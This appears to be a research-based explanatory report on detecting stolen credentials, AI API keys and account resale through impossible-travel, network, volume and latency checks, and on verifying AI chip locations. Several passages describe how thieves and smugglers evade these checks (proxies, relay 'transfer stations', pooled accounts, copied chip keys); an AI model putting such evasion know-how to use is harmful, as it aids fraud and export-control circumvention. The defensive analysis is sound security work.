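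The researchers checked the rules by examining 54 sessions from 20 accounts by hand, looking for phishing emails, suspicious email-forwarding rules, connections through the anonymity network Tor, and impossibly fast journeys. The rules flagged 34 sessions, of which 32 (94%) were the thief's, and missed 9 of the thief's 41 sessions (22%). The researchers report a false positive rate of 11%, but by their own counts the rules wrongly flagged 2 of the owners' 13 sessions (15%).

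A velocity check would do badly against thieves who appear to log in from near the owner. The rules detected no attacker activity in 60 hijacked accounts, and the researchers looked at ten of these more closely. In six, the thief had logged in only from states that the owner also used, perhaps through a proxy. Even a late alarm can help, though, because thieves were active for at least a day in 51% of the 159 accounts in the main analysis, and for at least a week in 37%.

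Large consumer sites seem to react more to a new place than to an impossible speed. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (Makowski and Pöhn, 2023) tested this in late 2022 with 14 new accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook. The researchers used a VPN to make logins appear to come from a neighbouring country and from another continent, sometimes instantly and sometimes after a realistic travel time. Google asked for extra proof on most accounts after realistic travel, but after instant travel it asked only on accounts that had needed a phone number at sign-up. Facebook blocked some accounts after foreign logins and reacted much the same whatever the travel time. Amazon sometimes asked users to retype the password and solve a puzzle, which would not stop a thief who had the password. The experiment was small, and the sites may have reacted to the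 VPN itself.

People who review the alarms make mistakes too. In *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 people judged simulated impossible-travel alerts modelled on real ones at a university. The researchers describe the set of 73 alerts as 30 true and 43 false, although their descriptions of the individual scenarios add up to 25 and 48. They chose the mix for the experiment, so it does not show how often real alarms are false. Each participant saw 50 alerts, with details such as failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood of a VPN. On average, about three-quarters of participants judged a given alert correctly. Some of the hardest alerts to judge were false alarms from phones that connected through their home country.

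More recent figures, from 2026, are for broader detectors and don't isolate the travel test. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.7% for a system that scores access to Amazon's cloud. Legitimate international travel caused about 38% of these errors, and automated software deployment caused another 31%. The rate fell to 4.1% after changes that included letting users announce their trips in advance. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested two standard tools on login records with 51 anomalies. One had a false positive rate of 4.2% and missed 68.6% of the anomalies, while the other had a false positive rate of 0% and missed 74.5%.

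Microsoft's own figure is also hard to interpret. In 2022, assafyatziv reported that the company had cut false positives by almost 75%, partly by excluding failed logins and VPNs, but did not give the rate before or after the change.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if theft is rare. Let N be the number of logins and p the share that are thefts. Let h be the share of thefts that raise an alarm, and f the share of legitimate logins that do. Then

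true alarms = N · p · h

false alarms = N · (1 − p) · f

and the share of alarms that are true is

p · h / [p · h + (1 − p) · f]

Suppose a service handles a million logins a day, 10 of them by thieves, and its test catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate logins. Each day the test raises 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 126 is true, even though the test classifies about 99.9% of all logins correctly.

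Catching more thefts would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the test caught all 10, that share would be about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, because that rate applies to almost every login. A 75% cut in false alarms, like the one at Microsoft, would leave about 250 a day, and if the test still caught 8 thefts, about 3% of the alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%, or one false alarm in 125,000 legitimate logins.

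The same calculation explains why the 94% from Shah and colleagues doesn't apply to ordinary logins. They looked only at hijacked accounts, where thieves were behind 41 of the 54 sessions they checked. If the same rules wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate logins at the example service, they would raise about 150,000 false alarms a day while catching about 8 thefts.

Even 1,008 alarms a day would take staff more than five hours to review at the pace of the participants in *Cry Wolf*, who took a median of 15.6 minutes for 50 alerts, or about 19 seconds each. If staff also misjudged a quarter of the true alarms, they would dismiss two of the eight thefts.

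A second sign helps much more than a better catch rate. Suppose the service keeps an alarm only if the device is also new, which is true of 90% of the thefts but only 1% of the false alarms. About 7 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so roughly 42% would be true. The gain is smaller if the two signs tend to occur together in legitimate logins, as when someone buys a new phone for a trip. It also depends on the thief's device looking different from the owner's. *Time Travelers Busted*, by the security company Huntress, similarly concludes from the company's own detector that impossible travel alone is not enough to tell whether a pair of logins is malicious.

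## Can the test catch a stolen AI API key or account?

A travel test is a poor way to catch a stolen API key, because a company may legitimately use one key on several continents at once. Rules that check which network or machine a request comes from work better, especially alongside a check on spending, but a thief inside the owner's network can get past most of them. The travel test works better on personal accounts, but thieves can still defeat it with a proxy, and it can't expose one operator who runs thousands of accounts.

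### How thieves obtain and resell access

Some stolen access comes from malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login software, studied a batch of this data that criminals gave away on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract paying customers. The batch came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The table shows the four providers with the most browser login tokens in Okta's main count.

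| Provider | Login tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon figures cover logins to all their services, so many of these tokens may be unrelated to AI. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends heavily on counting every Google login. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. Even an unexpired token may not work, for example because the owner's employer has spotted the leak and ended the session.

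Okta also found 24 Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter API keys that still worked. That is only about one key for every 245 machines, but losing a single key can be very expensive.

Other thieves target software developers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installs one, it steals keys from their machine and copies itself into the software they release next. Thieves also take over developers' accounts, which lets them create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off usage alerts.

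Some developers publish their keys by mistake. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which researchers at the security company Entro posted working keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Intruders first tried to use a key an average of 17 minutes after it was posted, and the fastest attempt came after nine minutes. Some intruders began by checking the account's spending or which AI models it could access. These checks give the owner a brief chance to act before the charges start.

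Thieves often resell access at a steep discount through a "transfer station", a gateway that passes buyers' requests on to AI providers. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for sale at 425 yuan, or about $60. Many buyers are developers who want cheap access. Other thieves use the keys themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys.

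In cases Unit 42 has handled, attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Google's investigators have seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Investigators singled out these cases, so the figures do not show what a typical theft costs.

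In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody realised for weeks. METR was not paying for the usage, so it probably didn't have a large bill to warn it.

### Why a key has no single place

A company can copy an API key to any number of machines, whereas a phone can only be in one place. The company might put the same key on servers in several regions, on the machines that test its software and on contractors' laptops. These machines may all send requests at the same moment, which breaks the single-user condition even though nobody has stolen the key.

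The company could partly restore the condition by creating a separate key for each purpose. If a key belongs only to the servers in Frankfurt, a request from Singapore is suspicious. But busy services add and remove servers during the day, so even that key may have dozens of legitimate users. Many companies are also far from giving each purpose its own key, as the figure from Otsuka and colleagues on shared keys shows.

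A transfer station distorts the picture in the opposite direction, because it makes many users look like one. It works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer pays the station and receives a key that works only there.
2. The buyer sends a request to the station, which checks the buyer's balance.
3. The station replaces the buyer's key with a stolen one and forwards the request to the AI provider.
4. The provider sends the answer to the station, which passes it on to the buyer.

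The provider sees the victim's key and the station's address, so hundreds of buyers in different cities can look like one busy server, and the provider's records show no travel between those cities. The only location conflict left to detect is between the station and the victim's own machines.

Unit 42 found that many stations run on the same few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api, which also switch between keys. The list of warning signs it published includes only 12 addresses that sent malicious requests, three of them almost identical. A provider could easily block all 12, but a station can move to new addresses.

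### Four rules for one key

An invented example shows how the possible rules differ. A company uses one key for a customer-service assistant. Its servers in Northern Virginia and Frankfurt, about 6,500 km apart, take turns sending a request every 30 seconds. A test runner, a temporary machine that tries out each new version of the software, starts up in Iowa several times a day, each time with a different address. The key normally costs $200 a day. Then a thief sells the key through a transfer station in Singapore, adding $20,000 a day to the bill.

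A velocity check fails even before any theft. A single user would have to travel at 780,000 km/h to get from Virginia to Frankfurt in 30 seconds. The servers send 2,880 requests a day, so the check would raise 2,879 false alarms a day even without the test runner. Most login alarms are false because theft is rare, but the problem here is more basic because normal use looks exactly like impossible travel.

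The company could set the software to ignore journeys between its own sites. The requests from Singapore would then stand out, but only because Singapore is not on the list of known sites, so the speed of travel adds almost nothing to the test. A thief who rented a server in Northern Virginia would appear to be close to the company's own servers and might not set off the alarm.

A list of allowed networks uses the same knowledge more directly. The company lists the addresses of its servers and test runners, and the provider rejects requests from anywhere else. Okta recommends such lists for API keys. The list blocks the station's first request, and it works even if the owner rarely uses the key, because it doesn't need a second use for comparison.

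If the test runner belongs to a hosting service whose customers share a large pool of addresses, the company has to put the whole pool on the list, and a thief may be able to rent a machine with one of those addresses. The list can also be too narrow. If the Frankfurt servers fail and the company moves the work to a new region, the provider will block the company's own requests until someone updates the list.

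Another rule could set off an alarm when a key is active on a network it has not used in the past 30 days and the day's cost exceeds five times the usual amount. The station's requests come from a new network, and together with normal use they would push the day's cost past $1,000 in a little over an hour. A new test runner would use too little to set off the alarm.

Real thefts can be even more obvious. The Hacker News (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim by a Reddit user that a stolen Google Cloud key led to $82,314 in charges in two days, compared with the usual $180 a month. That is nearly 7,000 times the normal daily cost. If the charges came in evenly, they would have passed five times the usual daily amount in about a minute. The software can only catch a theft that quickly if it counts usage as it happens. Unit 42 points out that many providers bill in cycles, so a customer who relies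 on the bill may find out far too late.

The volume rule misses thieves who spread their usage across many keys. A transfer station with 1,000 keys like this one could get the same $20,000 worth of usage by taking $20 a day from each, which would raise the cost of each key by only 10%. The rule can also raise a false alarm when the company launches its product in a new region, because both signs then appear.

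Customers can limit the damage even if they don't detect the theft. According to Okta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set usage caps on keys. In the example, a $1,000 daily cap would limit the loss to that amount each day, but the thief could use up the allowance and leave the company's assistant out of service.

### Tying a credential to one machine

The remaining rule flags use of a credential outside the machine that received it. It doesn't work with a key that many machines share, so the company first has to give each machine its own. AWS can do this automatically by giving each virtual machine (a rented computer that shares hardware with others) a temporary credential and replacing it every one to six hours.

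Netflix built a detector for these credentials in 2018. Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, explains that the obvious method is to keep a list of every address the company uses and look for requests from other addresses. Netflix had hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, as Duo's *Trailblazer Hunts Credential Abuse in AWS* reports, and they changed constantly. In such a large environment, Bengtson says, it can take more than 30 minutes to detect a theft with a full list. His method learns the addresses from AWS's activity log instead:

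1. When AWS gives a machine a credential, the log records it. The software adds a row to a table with the machine's identifier and the credential's name, but no address.
2. When the credential first appears in a request, the software copies the sender's address into the row.
3. The software compares every later request with that address, and raises an alarm if it differs.
4. Each time AWS renews the credential, the software keeps the row for at least another six hours. Rows for machines that no longer exist expire.

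The software can't check a request until it has a record of AWS issuing the credential. This matters only for the first six hours, because by then AWS has renewed every running machine's credential.

Legitimate requests can still show an unexpected address. AWS services sometimes make requests on a machine's behalf from Amazon's own addresses. A private connection to an AWS service can show a machine's private address instead of its public one. The company may also give a machine a new address, which the software can confirm in the log. These exceptions are much easier to check than a traveller's movements, because the cloud records them.

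If a thief uses the credential before the machine does, the software will record the thief's address as the correct one, but it will raise an alarm as soon as the real machine makes a request. Bengtson suggests running a script that makes a harmless request when the machine starts up, so that the machine almost always uses the credential first.

Netflix also blocked credentials from working outside its own environment, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. It still treated blocked attempts as a useful warning, although a developer having trouble could also cause them.

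GuardDuty, Amazon's monitoring service, now has similar alarms. AWS describes one that goes off if a virtual machine's credential is used from an address outside AWS. Thieves could avoid it by using the credential from their own AWS account, so AWS (2022) added another for credentials used from an address belonging to a different AWS account. GuardDuty now also applies both alarms to the credentials of some smaller units of software.

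GuardDuty's alarm for credentials used inside AWS compares accounts, so it would not go off if a thief moved a credential between two machines in the same account. Netflix's method could catch this, because the two machines normally have different addresses. However, some companies send the traffic of many machines through one shared gateway, so those machines would all appear to have the same address.

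GuardDuty can also raise false alarms when a company routes its cloud traffic through its own offices or through one central AWS account. AWS recommends that these customers switch off the alarm for those specific routes. If requests from an unfamiliar outside machine continue, GuardDuty learns to treat them as normal and stops raising alarms about that machine. This reduces repeated false alarms, but a customer who ignores the first alarm about a thief may not get many more.

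The table compares the rules on the example. The last row assumes that the company has replaced the shared key with a separate credential for each machine and uses Netflix's method.

| Rule | Company's servers and test runner | Thief in Singapore | Thief inside the company's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Constant false alarms | Lost among the false alarms | Missed |
| Allowed networks | Accepted if the list is up to date | Blocked at the first request | Missed |
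| New network and jump in volume | Usually accepted | Caught after about an hour | Missed because the network is familiar |
| Use outside the machine | Accepted, even at changing addresses | Caught at the first request | Caught only if the address changes |

The test runner causes less trouble for Netflix's method than for a list of allowed addresses. Each new machine gets a new credential, and the software records that machine's address, so nobody has to predict which addresses the hosting service will use.

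A thief inside the network is the hardest to catch. Bengtson describes an attack in which the thief tricks a program on one of the company's machines into sending requests, which come from the right address because the machine sent them. These requests lack the label that AWS's programming tools normally add, so the company can look for unfamiliar labels. This check probably won't catch a thief who has full control of the machine and can use the same tools as the owner.

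SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one such intrusion, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud and set up AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. To catch a thief like this, the company has to look at what the requests do and how many there are. GuardDuty has a model that learns which requests each user normally makes. A jump in volume can also reveal the thief, provided that the rule doesn't require the requests to come from a new network.

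### Hijacked accounts

A travel test makes more sense for a personal account than for a shared key, because a personal account usually has one owner. GuardDuty, for example, raises an alarm when a user logs in to the AWS website from several parts of the world at around the same time, but it uses the network and account rules for machines' credentials.

The test must cover more than logins, because a stolen session token lets a thief continue the victim's session without logging in. Okta's product therefore checks sessions in progress and reassesses the risk if the IP address or device changes.

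Okta also found that thieves have tools for avoiding these checks. Anti-detect browsers have fields for a stolen session token and a proxy. If the thief picks a proxy in the victim's city, the velocity check measures almost no distance. A search for overlapping sessions could still catch the thief, but only if the victim is online at the same time and the search can distinguish the two sessions.

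Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. Most of the unencrypted JSON web tokens (a common format) that Okta examined lasted from a few minutes to an hour. However, malware can also steal the longer-lived token that a program uses to get new ones. It is better to tie the session to the owner's device so that a copied token won't work elsewhere, but websites have only begun to support this.

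Okta reports that some AI providers respond to signs of a hijacking by logging the user out and removing the payment card from the account, but it doesn't name them or say how often they make mistakes. A false alarm does much less harm this way than if the provider closed the account, because the owner can log in and add the card again.

### Shared subscriptions

Friends who split a subscription, or a family that shares a password, can set off a collision test. The owner has agreed to the sharing, but it may still break the provider's terms. Even a single subscriber can set off the test by chatting on a phone while their AI agent works on a computer elsewhere.

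Some companies now sell collision tests to find account sharing. The payments company Stripe's *Multi-account and account sharing abuse evaluation (v2)* describes a signal for one account being used in several places at once. Stripe gives each login a score from 0 to 100. It suggests extra checks or a review for scores of 65 or higher, and blocking or further verification for scores of 75 or higher. The signal is still in preview, and Stripe gives no error rates for it.

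Resale is a much bigger problem for providers than sharing between friends. Tom's Hardware describes research on Chinese resellers who split Anthropic's $200 subscriptions among dozens of users. Suppose 40 buyers share one account, and each uses it for an hour at a random time in a 16-hour day. On average, 2.5 buyers would be active at any moment, so overlaps would be almost constant. Two friends with the same habits would overlap on only about one day in eight. A provider could therefore ignore occasional overlaps and act on constant ones, without using location.

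But resellers can avoid overlaps by pooling accounts. With the same 40 buyers, no more than six would be active at once about 99% of the time, so a reseller with six accounts could nearly always give each active buyer a separate one. Sending all the traffic through a single gateway would also hide the buyers' different locations.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse the Chinese AI company StepFun of a similar arrangement, in which it pooled employee accounts and distributed sessions among them. The agencies advise providers to compare how much an account uses with what its subscription costs, and to flag new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Both checks would also work on accounts that never overlap, but they could wrongly flag an enthusiastic new customer.

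Anthropic has tried to stop resellers earlier, when they open accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that the company introduced identity checks and that resellers were looking for ways around them. They could pay someone else to pass the check. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade that includes suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers of fake identities, and people who provide their biometric data.

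### One operator with thousands of accounts

A travel test is designed to detect several users sharing one identity, so it is unsuited to catching one operator who uses many identities. The best-documented cases of this reverse pattern involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own models, but AI providers object when competitors distil them without permission.

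In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

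The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen individual user could easily reach. If the operator gives each account its own fixed address, the account's apparent speed is always zero. All 24,000 accounts would then look like ordinary customers who never travel when tested one at a time. Closing an account also achieves little, because the network replaces it with a new one.

Anthropic had to compare accounts with one another. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent synchronised traffic. Information attached to the requests let Anthropic trace some accounts to individual researchers. In another campaign, similar information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic linked another group of accounts to MiniMax partly because the timing fitted the company's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly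 half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The content of the requests also exposed the campaigns. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

A single coincidence in timing is not enough to link two accounts. Among 24,000 accounts, there are about 288 million possible pairs. If each account independently started work at a random minute in a 16-hour day, about 300,000 pairs would start in the same minute by chance. Only about 0.3 pairs would be expected to match on three days in a row. Coincidental matches would be more common among real customers, since many programs start on the hour, so a provider would need several kinds of links before it could be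 confident. Shared payment details are not enough on their own either, because a company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation that reports similar patterns. It accuses six Chinese companies: the three in Anthropic's report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld, the agencies found groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and they advise providers to compare timing and behaviour across such groups. A travel test might catch some of the activity, since The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* mentions single accounts that appeared at many addresses.

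The advisory also suggests that the most useful links may not last. The Next Web reports that some operators sent requests through intermediaries that removed identifying information, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that they spread requests across several platforms. Each provider then sees only part of the activity, as two login services with separate logs would. Anthropic says it shares technical warning signs with other AI developers and cloud companies, and that in some cases partners had seen the same operators on their own systems.

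These reports show that providers can link accounts, but not how reliably. Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence but gives no false-alarm rate or estimate of how many campaigns it missed. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy rejected the agencies' allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

False alarms matter especially because the agencies recommend giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, so that the operators don't switch to other accounts. SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or a team testing models can look much like a distiller. A customer who sets off a false travel alarm can usually carry on after proving their identity, but one wrongly suspected of distillation might keep paying for worse answers without knowing about the mistake.

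## Can a location be measured instead of looked up?

A service can check a machine's location by measuring how long the machine takes to reply, instead of looking up its address. A quick reply rules out distant places, but a slow one proves little, as in Marques and Gasser's check of location databases. These measurements can expose many thieves who hide behind a distant proxy, and they could show that an AI chip is not in a country covered by US export restrictions. They help much less against stolen API keys, because a thief can copy a key to a machine in the right place.

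The main reason to measure location is that an IP address shows only where the last relay is. Thieves can therefore defeat a travel test with the proxy settings that Okta found in their tools. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites research on proxies that run on people's own devices, often without the owner's knowledge. Traffic from a home proxy looks like any other home connection, so checking it against a list of known VPN and data-centre addresses won't reveal the proxy.

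### What a fast reply proves

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a server sends a message and gets the reply T milliseconds later. The signal has covered the distance d, in kilometres, twice in that time, so

2d ≤ 200 · T, and therefore d ≤ 100 · T

A reply within 8 ms places the responder within 800 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and every machine on the way adds delay.

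These delays make slow replies almost useless. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an extreme example. A message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava and back, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

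The person being checked can add delay, which makes a device seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer than the travel time allows. Some methods estimate the device's position from several delays. These methods are easier to fool, and van Oorschot (2015) warns that an adversary can corrupt the measurements.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The server must send something unpredictable, such as a random number; otherwise the device could send its reply early. Producing the reply must also require a secret that only that device holds, or an accomplice near the server could answer instead.

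A stolen API key does not meet the second condition, so a thief can rent a machine near the victim that responds quickly and correctly appears to be nearby.

The limit also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links can be faster, so a cautious operator would use the speed of light in a vacuum. The formula then becomes d ≤ 150 · T, and a reply within 8 ms shows only that the device is within 1,200 km.

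### Finding a proxy by comparing two delays

Ramesh and colleagues designed CalcuLatency for companies that pay people to view adverts, because some users pretend to be in countries where the pay is better. The system compares the delay to the user's IP address with the delay to the user's browser. The two are usually close when there is no proxy, but a proxy makes the second delay longer because the first signal turns back at the proxy while the second travels on to the user.

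In one example, a user in India visits a server in the United States through a VPN in Canada. A round trip from the US server to the user's browser takes 250 ms, but a round trip to the VPN server takes only 35 ms. The 215 ms difference reveals the extra journey between the VPN server and the user.

The measurement works roughly as follows:

1. The server sends 100 short messages to the web page in the user's browser. Each contains a new random number that the browser must return. The server keeps the shortest delay.
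2. It checks how long the user's connection took to open. Some proxies open the connection themselves, so this delay covers only the trip to the proxy.
3. It sends five standard test messages, called pings, to the IP address.
4. Many home connections ignore pings, so the server also sends test packets that appear to belong to the open connection. Each packet expires after a set number of routers, and the router where it expires may send back an error message. The farthest router to answer gives another estimate of the delay to the address.
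5. The server chooses the most suitable of the delays from steps 2 to 4 and subtracts it from the browser's delay. A difference of more than 50 ms suggests a distant proxy.

A user who slows down the browser's replies only makes the difference larger.

The researchers tested the system on their own connections and on those of volunteers in 37 countries.

| | Researchers' tests | Volunteers' tests |
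|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | 49 | 161 |
| Direct connections above 50 ms | 1 | 2 |
| VPN or proxy connections | 842 | 122 |
| VPN or proxy connections above 50 ms | 750 (89%) | 78 (64%) |

One of the volunteers' two "direct" connections above 50 ms turned out to use Apple's privacy relay, so the system was right to flag it. The researchers report 2 false alarms in 210 direct connections, or 0.95%. With so few connections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%. At a service with a million logins a day, 0.95% would mean up to 9,500 false alarms, and many of the proxies the system correctly found would belong to honest customers. Ramesh and colleagues say the result should be only one signal among several.

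The researchers report a miss rate of 2.9%, although 136 of the 964 proxy connections (14.1%) stayed below 50 ms. They don't count 90 of these as misses because the proxy was within 650 miles (about 1,050 km) of the user. They also exclude 17 connections to VPN servers with false advertised locations and one that a volunteer had mislabelled. That leaves 28 misses, which they divide by all 964 connections. Removing the 108 excluded connections from that total would raise the miss rate to at least 3.3%.

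This method works best when the thief is far from the proxy. A thief on another continent who rents a proxy on the victim's street defeats a velocity check but is a good target for this method. Neither method is likely to detect a thief in the next town.

The 650-mile figure is a rule of thumb, because a signal in a straight fibre could travel 5,000 km and back in 50 ms. The method detects closer proxies only because ordinary routes are slower, so a thief with an unusually direct connection could be much more than 650 miles away without raising an alarm.

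A thief who controls the proxy could also delay its replies so that they take as long as the browser's. Ramesh and colleagues assume that most users can't do this because they rent their proxies. They add that a nearby router outside the thief's control may still answer the test packets. Running the browser on the rented machine would work better for the thief, because both signals would then end there.

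The method is unlikely to expose a transfer station because the AI provider can measure the delay only as far as the station. Ordinary API programs also don't run the web page script that returns the messages.

Later work applies the same idea from the position of a censor watching the traffic between the user and the proxy. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading internet censorship, the method in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) detected more than 70% of website visits across the tested locations, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It worked about equally well on nine of ten types of proxy. It detected only about 20% of single connections, and Lantern explains that most of these led to copies of web content stored within 5 ms of the proxy, so there was little extra delay to measure. Visits are easier to detect because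 each one opens several connections, any of which might stand out.

### Checking where an AI chip is

The method suits AI chips better than logins, because a chip can hold a secret key that is hard to copy. The main aim is to catch smugglers who take advanced chips to China despite US export controls. GPS is unsuitable for this because its signals are easy to fake, and IAPS cites an attack that cost about $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reports that GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of data centres.

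Brass and Aarne propose measuring delays to a network of trusted servers, called landmarks:

1. The manufacturer stores a different secret key in each chip.
2. The operator of the scheme, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, sets up landmarks in data centres at known locations.
3. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
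4. The landmark checks the signature and converts the delay into a circle around itself. The chip must be somewhere inside.
5. If several landmarks do this, the chip must be where their circles overlap. It passes if no restricted country lies in that area. Otherwise, officials can investigate.

IAPS illustrates this with real delays to a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply after about 9.3 ms, which places it within 933 km and rules out China. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 ms. That would only place the chip within 4,848 km, a range that includes much of China, so it would fail the check.

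The Tokyo result holds only if signals travel through fibre. If they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle would have a radius of about 1,400 km and just reach Shanghai, so a chip that had never left Japan would fail too. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this. But after experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne think the stricter limit might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

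As with login alarms, most failures would then be false alarms. If half of 100,000 legitimate chips and all of 1,000 smuggled chips failed, only about 2% of the failures would be smuggled chips. Officials would have to add landmarks or use other evidence to shorten the list of suspect chips.

IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks at most would cover the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. Most would have to be near restricted countries, in places such as East Asia and Eastern Europe. IAPS also thinks that existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support the scheme after a firmware update.

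### Could a smuggler fake the reply?

A relay alone doesn't help the smuggler. If a computer in Osaka passes the landmark's message to a chip in Shanghai, the signal still has to travel to Shanghai and back. Artificial delays don't help either, because they only enlarge the circle of possible locations.

Added delays are more useful to an attacker if the operator wants to know a chip's exact location. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. In other research, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimate by about 700 km. A hijacked landmark could also defeat the simpler test by reporting a shorter delay than it measured.

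IAPS worries more about private fibre lines, which avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. They can make a chip look nearer than its usual delay would suggest, although their signals still can't exceed the speed limit for fibre. The danger is greatest close to a border. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. Any looser limit could let a chip in Kaliningrad pass as a chip in Poland that is slow to reply. IAPS estimates that a private line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

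Copying the secret key would be a much more serious attack. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then use the chip in Shanghai while a computer in Tokyo used the key to send the landmarks fast, correctly signed replies.

If the chip and the computer both replied, their circles might not overlap, which would show that someone had copied the key. This collision test would not need an address database, but the smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip offline.

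Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware instead of by a key, much as phone companies once recognised phones by their transmitters. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. It would also have to be fast, because every extra 10 ms a chip takes to prove its identity adds 1,000 km to the radius of the circle it could be in.

Privacy is less of a problem than with GPS, because the circles are hundreds of kilometres wide. Brass and Aarne say the scheme would let owners prove roughly where their chips are without allowing invasive monitoring. But owners have little choice about taking part if refusing means losing access to the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* itself discusses limiting or disabling chips that fail the check, which would make false alarms much more harmful.

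### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check for AI chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports the bill.

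The committee's version doesn't require measured delays. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for smuggling "to the maximum extent practicable". It could use location signals or consist of periodic inspections.

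The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that inspections would suit data centres that are not connected to the internet. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean "unannounced", so a smuggler could bring the chips back before the inspectors arrive.

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but independent experts had already told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was built into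 its chips.

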